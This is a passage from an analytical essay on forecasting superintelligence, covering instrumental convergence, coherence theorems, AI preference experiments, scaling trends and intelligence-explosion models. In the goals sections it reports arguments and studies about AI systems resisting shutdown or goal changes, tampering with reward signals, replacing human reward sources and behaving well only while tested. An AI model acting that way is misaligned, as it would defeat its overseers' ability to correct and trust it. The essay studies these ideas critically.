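If a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two of waiting, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster would finish it in two years and three days, almost five times as fast. Thinking a million times faster would save only the three days. A better planner could reduce W by running experiments side by side or finding quicker ones, but could rarely reduce it to zero. More pointed out that businesses used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because companies had to reorganise around them. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he accepted that millions of fast minds working together would make impressively swift progress.

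More's objection doesn't lower the floor for work that consists of thinking, such as mathematics and much of software development, but it greatly weakens forecasts of how soon a superintelligence could cure a disease or build an industry.

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has argued that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably take no more than a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that fly at nearly the speed of light. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AIs will improve very quickly once they automate AI research. But it points out that almost nobody has estimated how hard it is to develop nanotechnology or such spacecraft, so nobody knows whether more and better workers would be enough.

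It proposes exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. A forecaster would choose one technology, state how many AI workers there are and what tools they have, and estimate how long they would need. It reports only one known public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plentiful robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks.

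Such estimates can also put a lower bound on the abilities of minds that nobody knows how to model. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much cleverer ones surely could too. But if the billion experts would fail, cleverer minds might still succeed, unless the obstacle is a law of nature or a wait that nobody can shorten.

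## Inferring goals and conduct

A billion digital experts might be able to develop molecular factories, but whether they would depends on their goals. Under Vingean uncertainty, a forecaster can be fairly sure of the result only when the goal is known. Forecasters have tried to infer a superintelligence's goals and conduct from what rationality requires of any agent, the mathematics of particular kinds of agent, the values of its makers, and competition between minds. The argument from rationality has been the most influential, and researchers have begun to test it on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

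### Different goals, same means

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two theses. Under the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The usual argument is short:

1. Intelligence is skill at learning what is true and at finding the means to an end.
2. Being good at finding means doesn't commit an agent to any particular end.
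3. So a mind could be as intelligent as anyone likes and want nothing except paperclips.

This claim is about what is possible, so it doesn't give probabilities. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that nobody can guess a superintelligence's goals. But he thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives.

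Bostrom's other thesis is instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar case in 2008, calling these intermediate goals "drives". The argument runs:

1. A superintelligence has some final goal.
2. Whatever the goal is, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the same goal, thinks better, has better technology and controls more resources.
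3. A rational agent does what makes its goal more likely to be achieved.
4. So a superintelligence will probably pursue all five.

Even a mind that wanted only to calculate digits of π would then have a reason to take matter that people need and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

Gallow mainly objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* makes the same distinction. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends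 on what an agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. He overlooks that an agent that needs an hour for what takes a person a career gives up less of almost anything else it might want.

Gallow then tested the conclusion with a model. An agent called Sia gives every possible world a number for how much she would like it. The forecaster knows nothing about her desires, so treats the numbers as independent draws from the same symmetric distribution. For any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear only when she chooses among three or more acts.

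Suppose a mind can choose between three acts. One leads to a known outcome, while each of the other two could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability. If the value the mind places on each outcome is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the average of four values has half the spread of a single value, so the predictable act is more likely than either of the others to be the best or the worst. It is best 40% of the time, and each of the others 30%. Gallow found three biases in what a mind with random desires would choose: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He found none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources as such. If anything, a mind that improves its own thinking leaves more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

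The bias towards acts that leave more choices for later can be large. For example, Sia might have ten complete plans with known outcomes. In one, she stops at once. In the other nine, she first builds a power station, then uses it for a different purpose in each. If each plan is equally likely to be the best by her standards, there is a 90% chance that she starts by building the power station.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. If one action keeps more final states within reach than another, and the states are suitably symmetrical, the first action is better under most ways of assigning the rewards. Being switched off is a single state, so avoiding it is better under most assignments.

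The theorems are sound, but their results depend on how the modeller counts outcomes. If Sia could stop at once in nine different ways and might care which, the odds in the example would fall to even. Gallow objects that Turner's team defined outcomes without regard to how the agent reached them, whereas a real agent might care about that too. The theorems also assume perfect optimisers and rewards spread evenly over the possibilities, but developers don't choose goals at random. Having more options also need not mean having power over people.

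Philosophers dispute even the bias towards keeping one's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because dropping a goal doesn't mean neglecting any goal the agent still has. But an agent that judges each act by its effect on the future would reject an act it expected to change its goals, whether or not rationality requires this.

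### Whether a capable mind must be coherent

Another argument from rationality concerns the form of a mind's preferences. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives every outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and picks the act with the highest total. The coherence argument tries to show that advanced minds will behave this way:

1. By certain theorems, an agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some way the agent cares about and better in none.
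2. Sufficiently advanced agents won't choose dominated strategies.
3. So we can describe them as maximising expected utility.

People who accept the conclusion often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that no theorem supports the first premise. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Their theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The "complete class theorem" does, but it assumes two of those four conditions.

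One of those is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's counterexample is an agent choosing between its long-lost wedding album and a Fabergé egg, with no preference for either. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg, but it may still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

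The traditional worry is that a trader could exploit the gap:

1. The agent has the egg and swaps it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg.
2. It then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either.
3. It now has the egg and is a dollar poorer.

Thornley's agent escapes by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it keeps the album. He shows that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are consistent and the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the underlying claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

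So a superintelligence could avoid being exploited without valuing everything on a single scale. It might still be dangerous, because an agent with no preference between eggs and albums may want as many of both as it can get. Nor could we predict its conduct from a proof that it must maximise utility, since even a machine that only hums maximises a utility function that gives 1 for humming and 0 for everything else.

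### Deducing conduct from an agent's design

In *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) proposed the narrower method of defining a class of agents mathematically and then working out how every member would behave. They focused on agents related to AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computation, because its definition is complete enough to support proofs.

Their main example is a 2011 result by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who asked what such agents would do if they could alter their own input. An agent built to maximise a reward signal compares plans by the reward it expects. Suppose doing its assigned task yields a reward of 0.6 per step, while tampering with the signal yields nothing for ten steps and then 1 per step for ever. The two plans yield the same total after 25 steps, and tampering yields more after that, so an agent that looks more than 25 steps ahead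 will tamper. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare this to experiments in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuits and stopped eating.

Some designs avoid this flaw. Ring and Orseau found that an agent that seeks knowledge, for example, would not fake its input, because faked input would teach it nothing. In 2012 Hibbard showed that an agent could also avoid the problem by scoring its model of the world, provided that it knew something about the world beforehand. Such an agent gains nothing by faking the signal, because it predicts that doing so won't improve the world. More worryingly, Daniel Dewey concluded that agents that depend on people for their rewards would try to replace those people with a more reliable source of reward.

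These predictions are firm for the agents they describe, but a forecaster has to show that a real mind would be such an agent. Developers use rewards to adjust a model during training, and the trained model may not aim at reward. Systems do often learn during training to exploit loopholes in their scoring, which Heylighen compares to King Midas's wish for gold. But a system can learn such a trick because it scored well, without wanting the score.

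### Predicting from the makers' values

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's singularity, Bostrom suggested inferring a superintelligence's goals from its origins. People will make it, or become it, so they can influence its values. It will then use its advanced technology to reshape the world to suit those values. Forecasters therefore need to predict which values the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.

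Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. Each plausible value defines an end state that contains as much of that value as possible, and once events are on the track towards one of these states, they continue until they reach it. If this is right, a forecaster would have a fairly short list of possible futures. Bostrom admitted that the list might not be very informative, because it could be hard to calculate which arrangement of matter contains the most of a given value.

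The hypothesis assumes that a mind's makers succeed in giving it the values they intend. Bostrom allowed for a serious mistake but treated it as an exception. He thought a superintelligence could be devoted to park benches, but found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. Developers of language models train them on vast amounts of text and then adjust the results instead of writing values in directly, so even developers with ordinary aims could produce a mind with goals nobody chose.

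The superintelligence must also keep its values permanently and face no rival strong enough to block it. If several minds with different values shared the world, the outcome would depend on how they bargained or fought, so knowing what each wanted would not be enough to predict it.

### Predicting from competition

When many minds compete, a forecaster can ask which kinds will become common, whatever their designers intended. Hanson uses this reasoning in his forecasts about emulated brains and in his 1998 paper on interstellar colonisation, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. If colonists can't travel faster than light, the settlers at the frontier will mostly descend from those who spread fastest. Hanson could therefore predict how long they would stop at each place and how many new ships they would send, without knowing what advanced civilisations prefer.

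Suppose 1% of digital minds spend everything they earn on copying themselves and double in number each year. The other 99% spend part of their income on art and grow by 40% a year. If copies inherit their parents' priorities, the dedicated copiers become a majority after 13 years and make up about 99% after 26, even if no individual mind changes its goals.

Forecasts based on selection apply only if copies inherit differences that affect how fast they multiply, and if nobody interferes for a long time. A government that limited copying, or a single superintelligence in control, could stop this selection. While people decide which systems to run, selection also favours systems that people find useful.

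Heylighen draws the opposite conclusion from evolution. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves, and natural selection removed those that lacked the drive to do it. Language models never had to keep themselves alive, and they get their goals from users, so he thinks they have no motive to survive or dominate. He also argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. In his view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step.

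His account explains why today's models needn't share an animal's drives, but it doesn't rule out those drives in later models. If AI agents began to copy themselves and compete for computers, they would meet the conditions that he says produced such drives in animals. A mind with no urge to survive could also try to stay switched on if that helped it do something a user asked for.

### What language models prefer

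In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models pairs of these outcomes and made each model pick one from each pair, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option.

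The team then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average and a spread. If two averages differ by one unit and the combined spread is also one unit, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time. This scheme predicted the choices of more capable models better. Those models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

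Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers get the values they intend. More capable models also had more similar utilities, probably because they learn from overlapping text. This convergence is a reason not to treat the goals of such systems as random, even though the orthogonality thesis allows any combination of goals and intelligence.

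The evidence on convergent goals was mixed. More capable models were more averse to gaining power by force, while models' liking for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with capability. But more capable models objected more to futures in which their own preferences, especially the strongest ones, had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models resist changes to their values.

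### Whether the preferences move anything

Choosing between two sentences is very different from acting. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the preference test on seven newer models and again found consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of choices kept back for checking. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures. In each prompt, they promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Language models then judged pairs of results without seeing the promises.

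| Version tested | Compared with | Share of decided contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of an outcome the model ranks high | Promise of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Promise of a harmful outcome | No promise | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal to work hard helped in 25. So the models could do better work, but the prospect of something they had ranked highly didn't lead them to do it. However, they did worse work for harmful causes, which their training had probably taught them to reject. Some values therefore affected their conduct, though not the ones the ranking measured. The experiment covered only the quality of short pieces of writing, and a preference might matter more when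 an agent has to choose between actions.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied a stricter test. They gave six models a description of a person and asked for the most that person would pay for various flights, flats and hotel rooms. If one flight is worth $300 to someone and another $250, a $50 difference in price should make the two equally attractive. When asked for that difference directly, the models persistently gave answers that disagreed with their separate valuations, and no single utility function fitted both. The result shows that models can rank options consistently and still give inconsistent amounts for them. It is little evidence about any goals of the models' own, because they were judging on someone else's behalf.

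### Consistent errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal would make the same mistake each time, while a muddled one would make different mistakes. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. The team defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

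The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times. The questions came from tests of science, general knowledge, programming and attitudes to AI safety, and the models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors scattered. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical surface by moving downhill in steps. As model size increased, bias fell faster than scatter, as if the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

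Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they feared that badly chosen training objectives could make consistent errors dominate as models improve.

In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM criticized the definition of incoherence. Because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, it can rise while the model becomes far more reliable. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, so its incoherence is 25%. A stronger model with a squared bias of 0.001 and a variance of 0.009 has an incoherence of 90%, but only a fortieth of the error. A commenter added that playing at random is the best strategy in some games, and this measure could count it as incoherent. One member of the team conceded in the discussion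 that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence.

The finding that answers scatter more after long reasoning is also open to doubt. Models think longer about harder questions, so the team compared long and short attempts at the same question and still found more scatter in the long ones. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one. The scatter would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

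*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a system can have consistent preferences and still make different mistakes each time it attempts a hard task. Forecasters would most like to know whether a system keeps working towards one goal, but neither study followed a system for months to find out.

### From today's models to much stronger ones

In the discussion of RobertM's post, another member of the team defended extrapolating from simple measured relationships between a model's size and its errors. These relationships have often held from toy systems up to highly capable ones, so he trusted them more than thought experiments. That record is impressive, but it mostly concerns total error. Researchers started measuring how the error divides into bias and scatter more recently, and the relation between that split and model size already differs from one experiment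 to the next.

Evidence from today's AI models applies most directly to minds built in a similar way. A superintelligence trained on human text might inherit the shared preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found in current language models, but an emulated brain or a design from some future science might not. Even a mind similar to today's models might recognise a test and behave well only until it ended. Its behaviour during the test would then be a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

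Present models are better evidence against sweeping claims about what skill requires. The seven models that Zhou and Ackerman tested write competently even though their ranked preferences don't motivate the writing, so competent writing doesn't require a mind to act on its preferences in everything it does. Planning over years may still require that. Developers want systems that can carry out long projects, and training for that could produce steadier goals than any model in these studies had.

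A system that outperformed large groups of experts, trained by methods like those of 2026, might resist an attempt to change its goals. Gallow's model gives a slight reason to think so, and the stated preferences of larger models are further evidence for it. But those preferences have so far had little effect on what models do, and developers can train against resistance. A forecaster should take the possibility seriously without treating resistance as a consequence of intelligence.

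## Extending measured trends beyond the human range

Researchers have measured AI progress closely since about 2020, and a forecaster can extend those trends past the human level. The forecast depends heavily on what the researchers measured and which equation the forecaster fits to the data.

### What the curves measure

Scaling laws relate the computation that goes into training a model to how well the model then predicts text. The measure is called loss, and it is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls roughly as a small power of the computation, C:

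loss ∝ C^−0.05

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, which by this formula lowers the loss by 7% a year. They add that scaling laws have predicted improvement very well over a limited range, but that the curves eventually flatten and some simple versions of the laws have failed.

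Loss can't fall to zero, because a writer could continue most sentences in several ways and no reader can always predict which. A given loss also doesn't correspond to a known set of abilities. If the formula still held with a million times more computation, the loss would halve, but the formula doesn't predict what a model with half the loss could do.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure abilities more directly, but each covers only a narrow range of difficulty. In 2025 Anson Ho and other researchers combined many of them into one scale. Suppose a model scores 50% on a test at its own level, 88% on a test two units easier and 12% on a test two units harder. If an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%, the newer model is two units ahead. If the newer model scores 12% on a hard test and the latest model scores 50%, the latest is two units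 ahead of the newer one. The latest model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, even though the two never took the same test.

Ho's team used this method to estimate that AI algorithms become about 6 times more efficient each year, the higher of the two figures Genewein and colleagues cite. The method works only while each test has some models scoring between zero and full marks. It also assumes that a single quantity underlies all the scores, which is doubtful when abilities are as uneven as they were in 2026.

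The AI evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means that the model has even odds on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model itself works for two hours.

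METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* calculates from the revised data that growth has sped up to about tenfold a year, but forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In three years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 14 working weeks at the 3.3-fold rate, or eight working years at the tenfold rate.

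Even the starting point is hard to measure. METR says its confidence intervals are very wide and the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. It timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. By August 2026 its longest tasks took 16 hours, and it said the test could not measure horizons beyond that.

The trend in cost is easier to extend because the work stays the same. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms divide the computing cost of a fixed AI job by at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. This trend could continue even if the best models stopped improving, but it describes only how widely people could use abilities that AI already has.

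### When a test runs out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to work out the rules by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. Scores on such tests also depend partly on how the testers connect the model to the games.

Steady progress can take a model's score from almost nothing to full marks within months, which can look like a sudden leap. If a model's odds of solving a task roughly triple every month, starting from 1%, its monthly scores would be 3%, 9%, 24%, 50%, 76%, 91%, 97% and 99%. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but the score rises fastest around the fourth month because most of the tasks are then close to the model's level.

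Once a system gets a perfect score, the test provides almost no further information about its ability. A system that fails 3% of the time would pass a hundred tasks in a row about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability at those tasks, and it gives no information about harder ones. On a joined scale, a perfect score is as consistent with a model slightly above the test's level as with one a thousand units above it.

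*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and staff of the research organisation RAND checked, observes that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. It recommends writing new questions continuously and keeping some secret so that models can't train on them. But people who write tests for a superintelligence would need to be able to mark its answers. They can do this for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check, but much less easily for political advice. Games between AI systems don't need a human marker, because the rules determine who won, and the ratings have no fixed maximum.

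### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. The Elo scale used in chess is logarithmic, so each additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, by about a third each year.

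*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses chess to show that a statement such as "progress is exponential" may reflect the choice of scale more than the machine being measured. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is, and even if they could rank every AI system by it, they would still have to decide how far apart to place the systems on a scale. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

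Some conclusions don't depend on the scale used. If a quantity goes to infinity at a certain time, so does its logarithm, so a forecaster asking whether growth will do that can use either. But the choice of measure matters when one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a system fails in 5% of the hours it works, and engineers cut that rate by one percentage point a year. Its average time between failures would start at 20 hours, rise to 25, 33, 50 and 100 over the next four years, and become infinite in the fifth. The infinite value would mean only that the system had stopped making mistakes at one kind of task.

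Ord points out that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean perfect reliability on the sort of routine computer work that METR tests. A system could achieve that and still be bad at learning from few examples or at having original ideas. Another system might solve much harder problems with far less computation.

The title of one LessWrong post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives a figure of more than 800,000 years. Numbers this large can arise when a forecaster estimates the task length at which a model stops doing better than people. Suppose a model leads people by two units of log-odds of success on one-minute tasks. If its lead shrinks by 0.2 units each time the task length doubles, people catch up after ten doublings, at 17 hours. If the lead shrinks by 0.05 units, they catch up after forty doublings, at about two million years, and if it doesn't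 shrink, they never do. A comment under the post reports that Claude 4.5's odds of success fell with task length at basically the same rate as people's, but warns that the data are noisy. A small error in the measured rate could therefore change the estimate from hours to millions of years.

### Four curves with the same beginning

Many forecasters model AI that improves AI with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

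A is capability, t is time, k sets the pace, and r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. If r is 1, it grows exponentially. Any r above 1 gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time.

Take r = 2, k = 0.1 a year and A = 1 at the start.

1. The equation becomes dA/dt = 0.1A², or dA/A² = 0.1 dt.
2. Adding up both sides from the start gives 1 − 1/A = 0.1t.
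3. So A = 1/(1 − 0.1t).

Suppose capability C starts at 1 and grows at a rate of C^r/10 per year. If r = 2, capability reaches 2 after five years, 10 after nine years and 100 after 9.9 years, and goes to infinity at ten years. The date when it becomes infinite is very sensitive to r. If r = 1.1, that date moves from ten years to a hundred, and if r = 1, capability never becomes infinite.

Ord shows that growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, capability grows double-exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's output rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" but preferred this equation, because he couldn't see how a finite world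 would contain infinite knowledge.

The table compares four curves that all start at 1 and grow at first by 10% a year.

| Growth | Formula | 2 years | 5 years | 9 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, with a maximum of 10 | 10/(1 + 9e^(−t/9)) | 1.22 | 1.62 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Exponential | e^(0.1t) | 1.22 | 1.65 | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Double-exponential | e^(e^(0.1t) − 1) | 1.25 | 1.91 | 4.3 | 595 |
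| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.25 | 2.00 | 10 | Infinite since year 10 |

After two years, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than 3%. No existing measure of AI capability is close to that accurate, so two years of data would fit all four curves. After five years, a careful observer could probably tell the top pair from the bottom pair but would still struggle to tell the hyperbola from the double exponential.

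Waiting for more data helps less than one might expect, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the curve. Slow growth can later speed up, and fast growth can slow down. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30%. If that pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is about 1,300-fold in the first year. A never becomes infinite, though many people would take those growth rates for a hyperbola. A famous 1960 model fitted world population with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth began to slow long before then.

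### Each round has to get shorter

Equations like these model improvement as continuous, as if a better AI began to improve itself the instant it became better. In reality, people or AIs have to design, build and deploy the next system. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a true singularity is possible.

If growth comes in rounds that each take at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the individual steps. With r = 2, for example, the equation gives a hyperbola when growth is continuous but only a double exponential when it comes in rounds of fixed length. Capability that grows in rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit.

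Ray Solomonoff described a process of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If no round can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to produce a new chip, the first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that, growth is extremely fast but only exponential, with speed doubling every three months, or increasing 16-fold a year.

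In Ord's analysis, whether there is a singularity depends on how quickly successive rounds of improvement get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each round adds. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by an astronomical and rising factor. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, so there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

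An AI agent can already complete some rounds of improvement in seconds by rewriting the software tools around it, but training a new model takes months and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Ord expects that the quick changes would soon stop helping on their own. He finds it very unlikely that the time taken by the whole process can shrink towards zero, and thinks this limit on speed could take effect well before intelligence reaches any maximum. In that case, growth would speed up while machines replaced people in each round, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off.

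### Where growth may stop

The level at which it stops need not be the highest that any mind could reach. Ord lists several ceilings:

- Intelligence itself has limits, since even an ideal reasoner has to experiment and cannot win every game or predict every chaotic system.
- The resources within reach limit what the best possible design can do. The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and spreading further is slow.
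- The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best neural network may fall far short of the best program for the same hardware.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, especially skills that people can't put into words.
- The first system to improve itself may have flaws that stop its progress before any of these.

Only the first two limits on Ord's list hold for every mind. Each of the others applies to a particular technology, and a different technology might exceed it. The list suggests that intelligence explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels, but forecasters often assume the result will be at the top of the list, almost perfectly rational. The physical headroom of 24 to 33 orders of magnitude doesn't show where an explosion will end, since it could stop with most of that headroom unused.

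### The case for rapid growth

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate the speed and size of such an explosion without assuming that it reaches infinity. They imagined an AI company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems thinking 30 times as fast. They held the number of chips constant, so all further progress had to come from software.

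Their forecast depends on three estimates. First, they estimate that software progress will initially jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. Second, they estimate that software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. Third, they estimate that the return to research is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This return is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They also call it r, and although it is different from the exponent in the growth equation, progress again accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

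They estimated that the explosion has about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years.

Most of the speed in the middle of that range comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so software advancing at eight times its usual pace brings four years of progress a year before any feedback begins. The feedback itself is gentle at the median. Each doubling of software takes

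2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p is lower when parallel researchers get in each other's way more. With r = 1.2 and, say, p = 0.3, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. After twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, progress is only twice as fast as at the start. The forecast therefore leans heavily on the estimate of the jump, which comes partly from surveys of AI researchers and partly from judgement.

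To illustrate what such progress would mean, Davidson and Houlden use a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A millionfold rise in effective compute might turn 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts into 30 million, each thinking four times faster than before. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between that expert and a typical one. This estimate uses differences between people as a unit for measuring ability beyond the human range, where nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale still represent equal increases in ability. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

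*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model that includes research outside software and the extra money that growth provides to fund research. In this model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. By Ord's argument, that date is better read as the time by which the equations must have stopped describing the world.

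### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. His target is the claim that the general intelligence of machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

1. The claim is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
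2. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the whole is only ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into shortages of energy, money and materials, and eventually into the laws of physics.
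5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil.

Davidson's models already allow for ideas getting harder to find, so their forecasts depend on how quickly this happens. One of Thorstad's own examples suggests that growth can still be rapid. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, but companies kept the number of transistors doubling every two years by spending far more on research. An 18-fold increase in effort is about four doublings, while the transistor count doubled about 21 times. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that is a return of around 5, far above the 1 that an explosion requires. This return may not apply to AI software, partly because chip research also depended on expensive factories. For software the evidence is much closer to the threshold,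 so small errors matter. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to the sceptics that Davidson co-wrote, gave one such estimate a lower bound of 0.082, and a reader of the post announcing it pointed out that the source gave 0.82.

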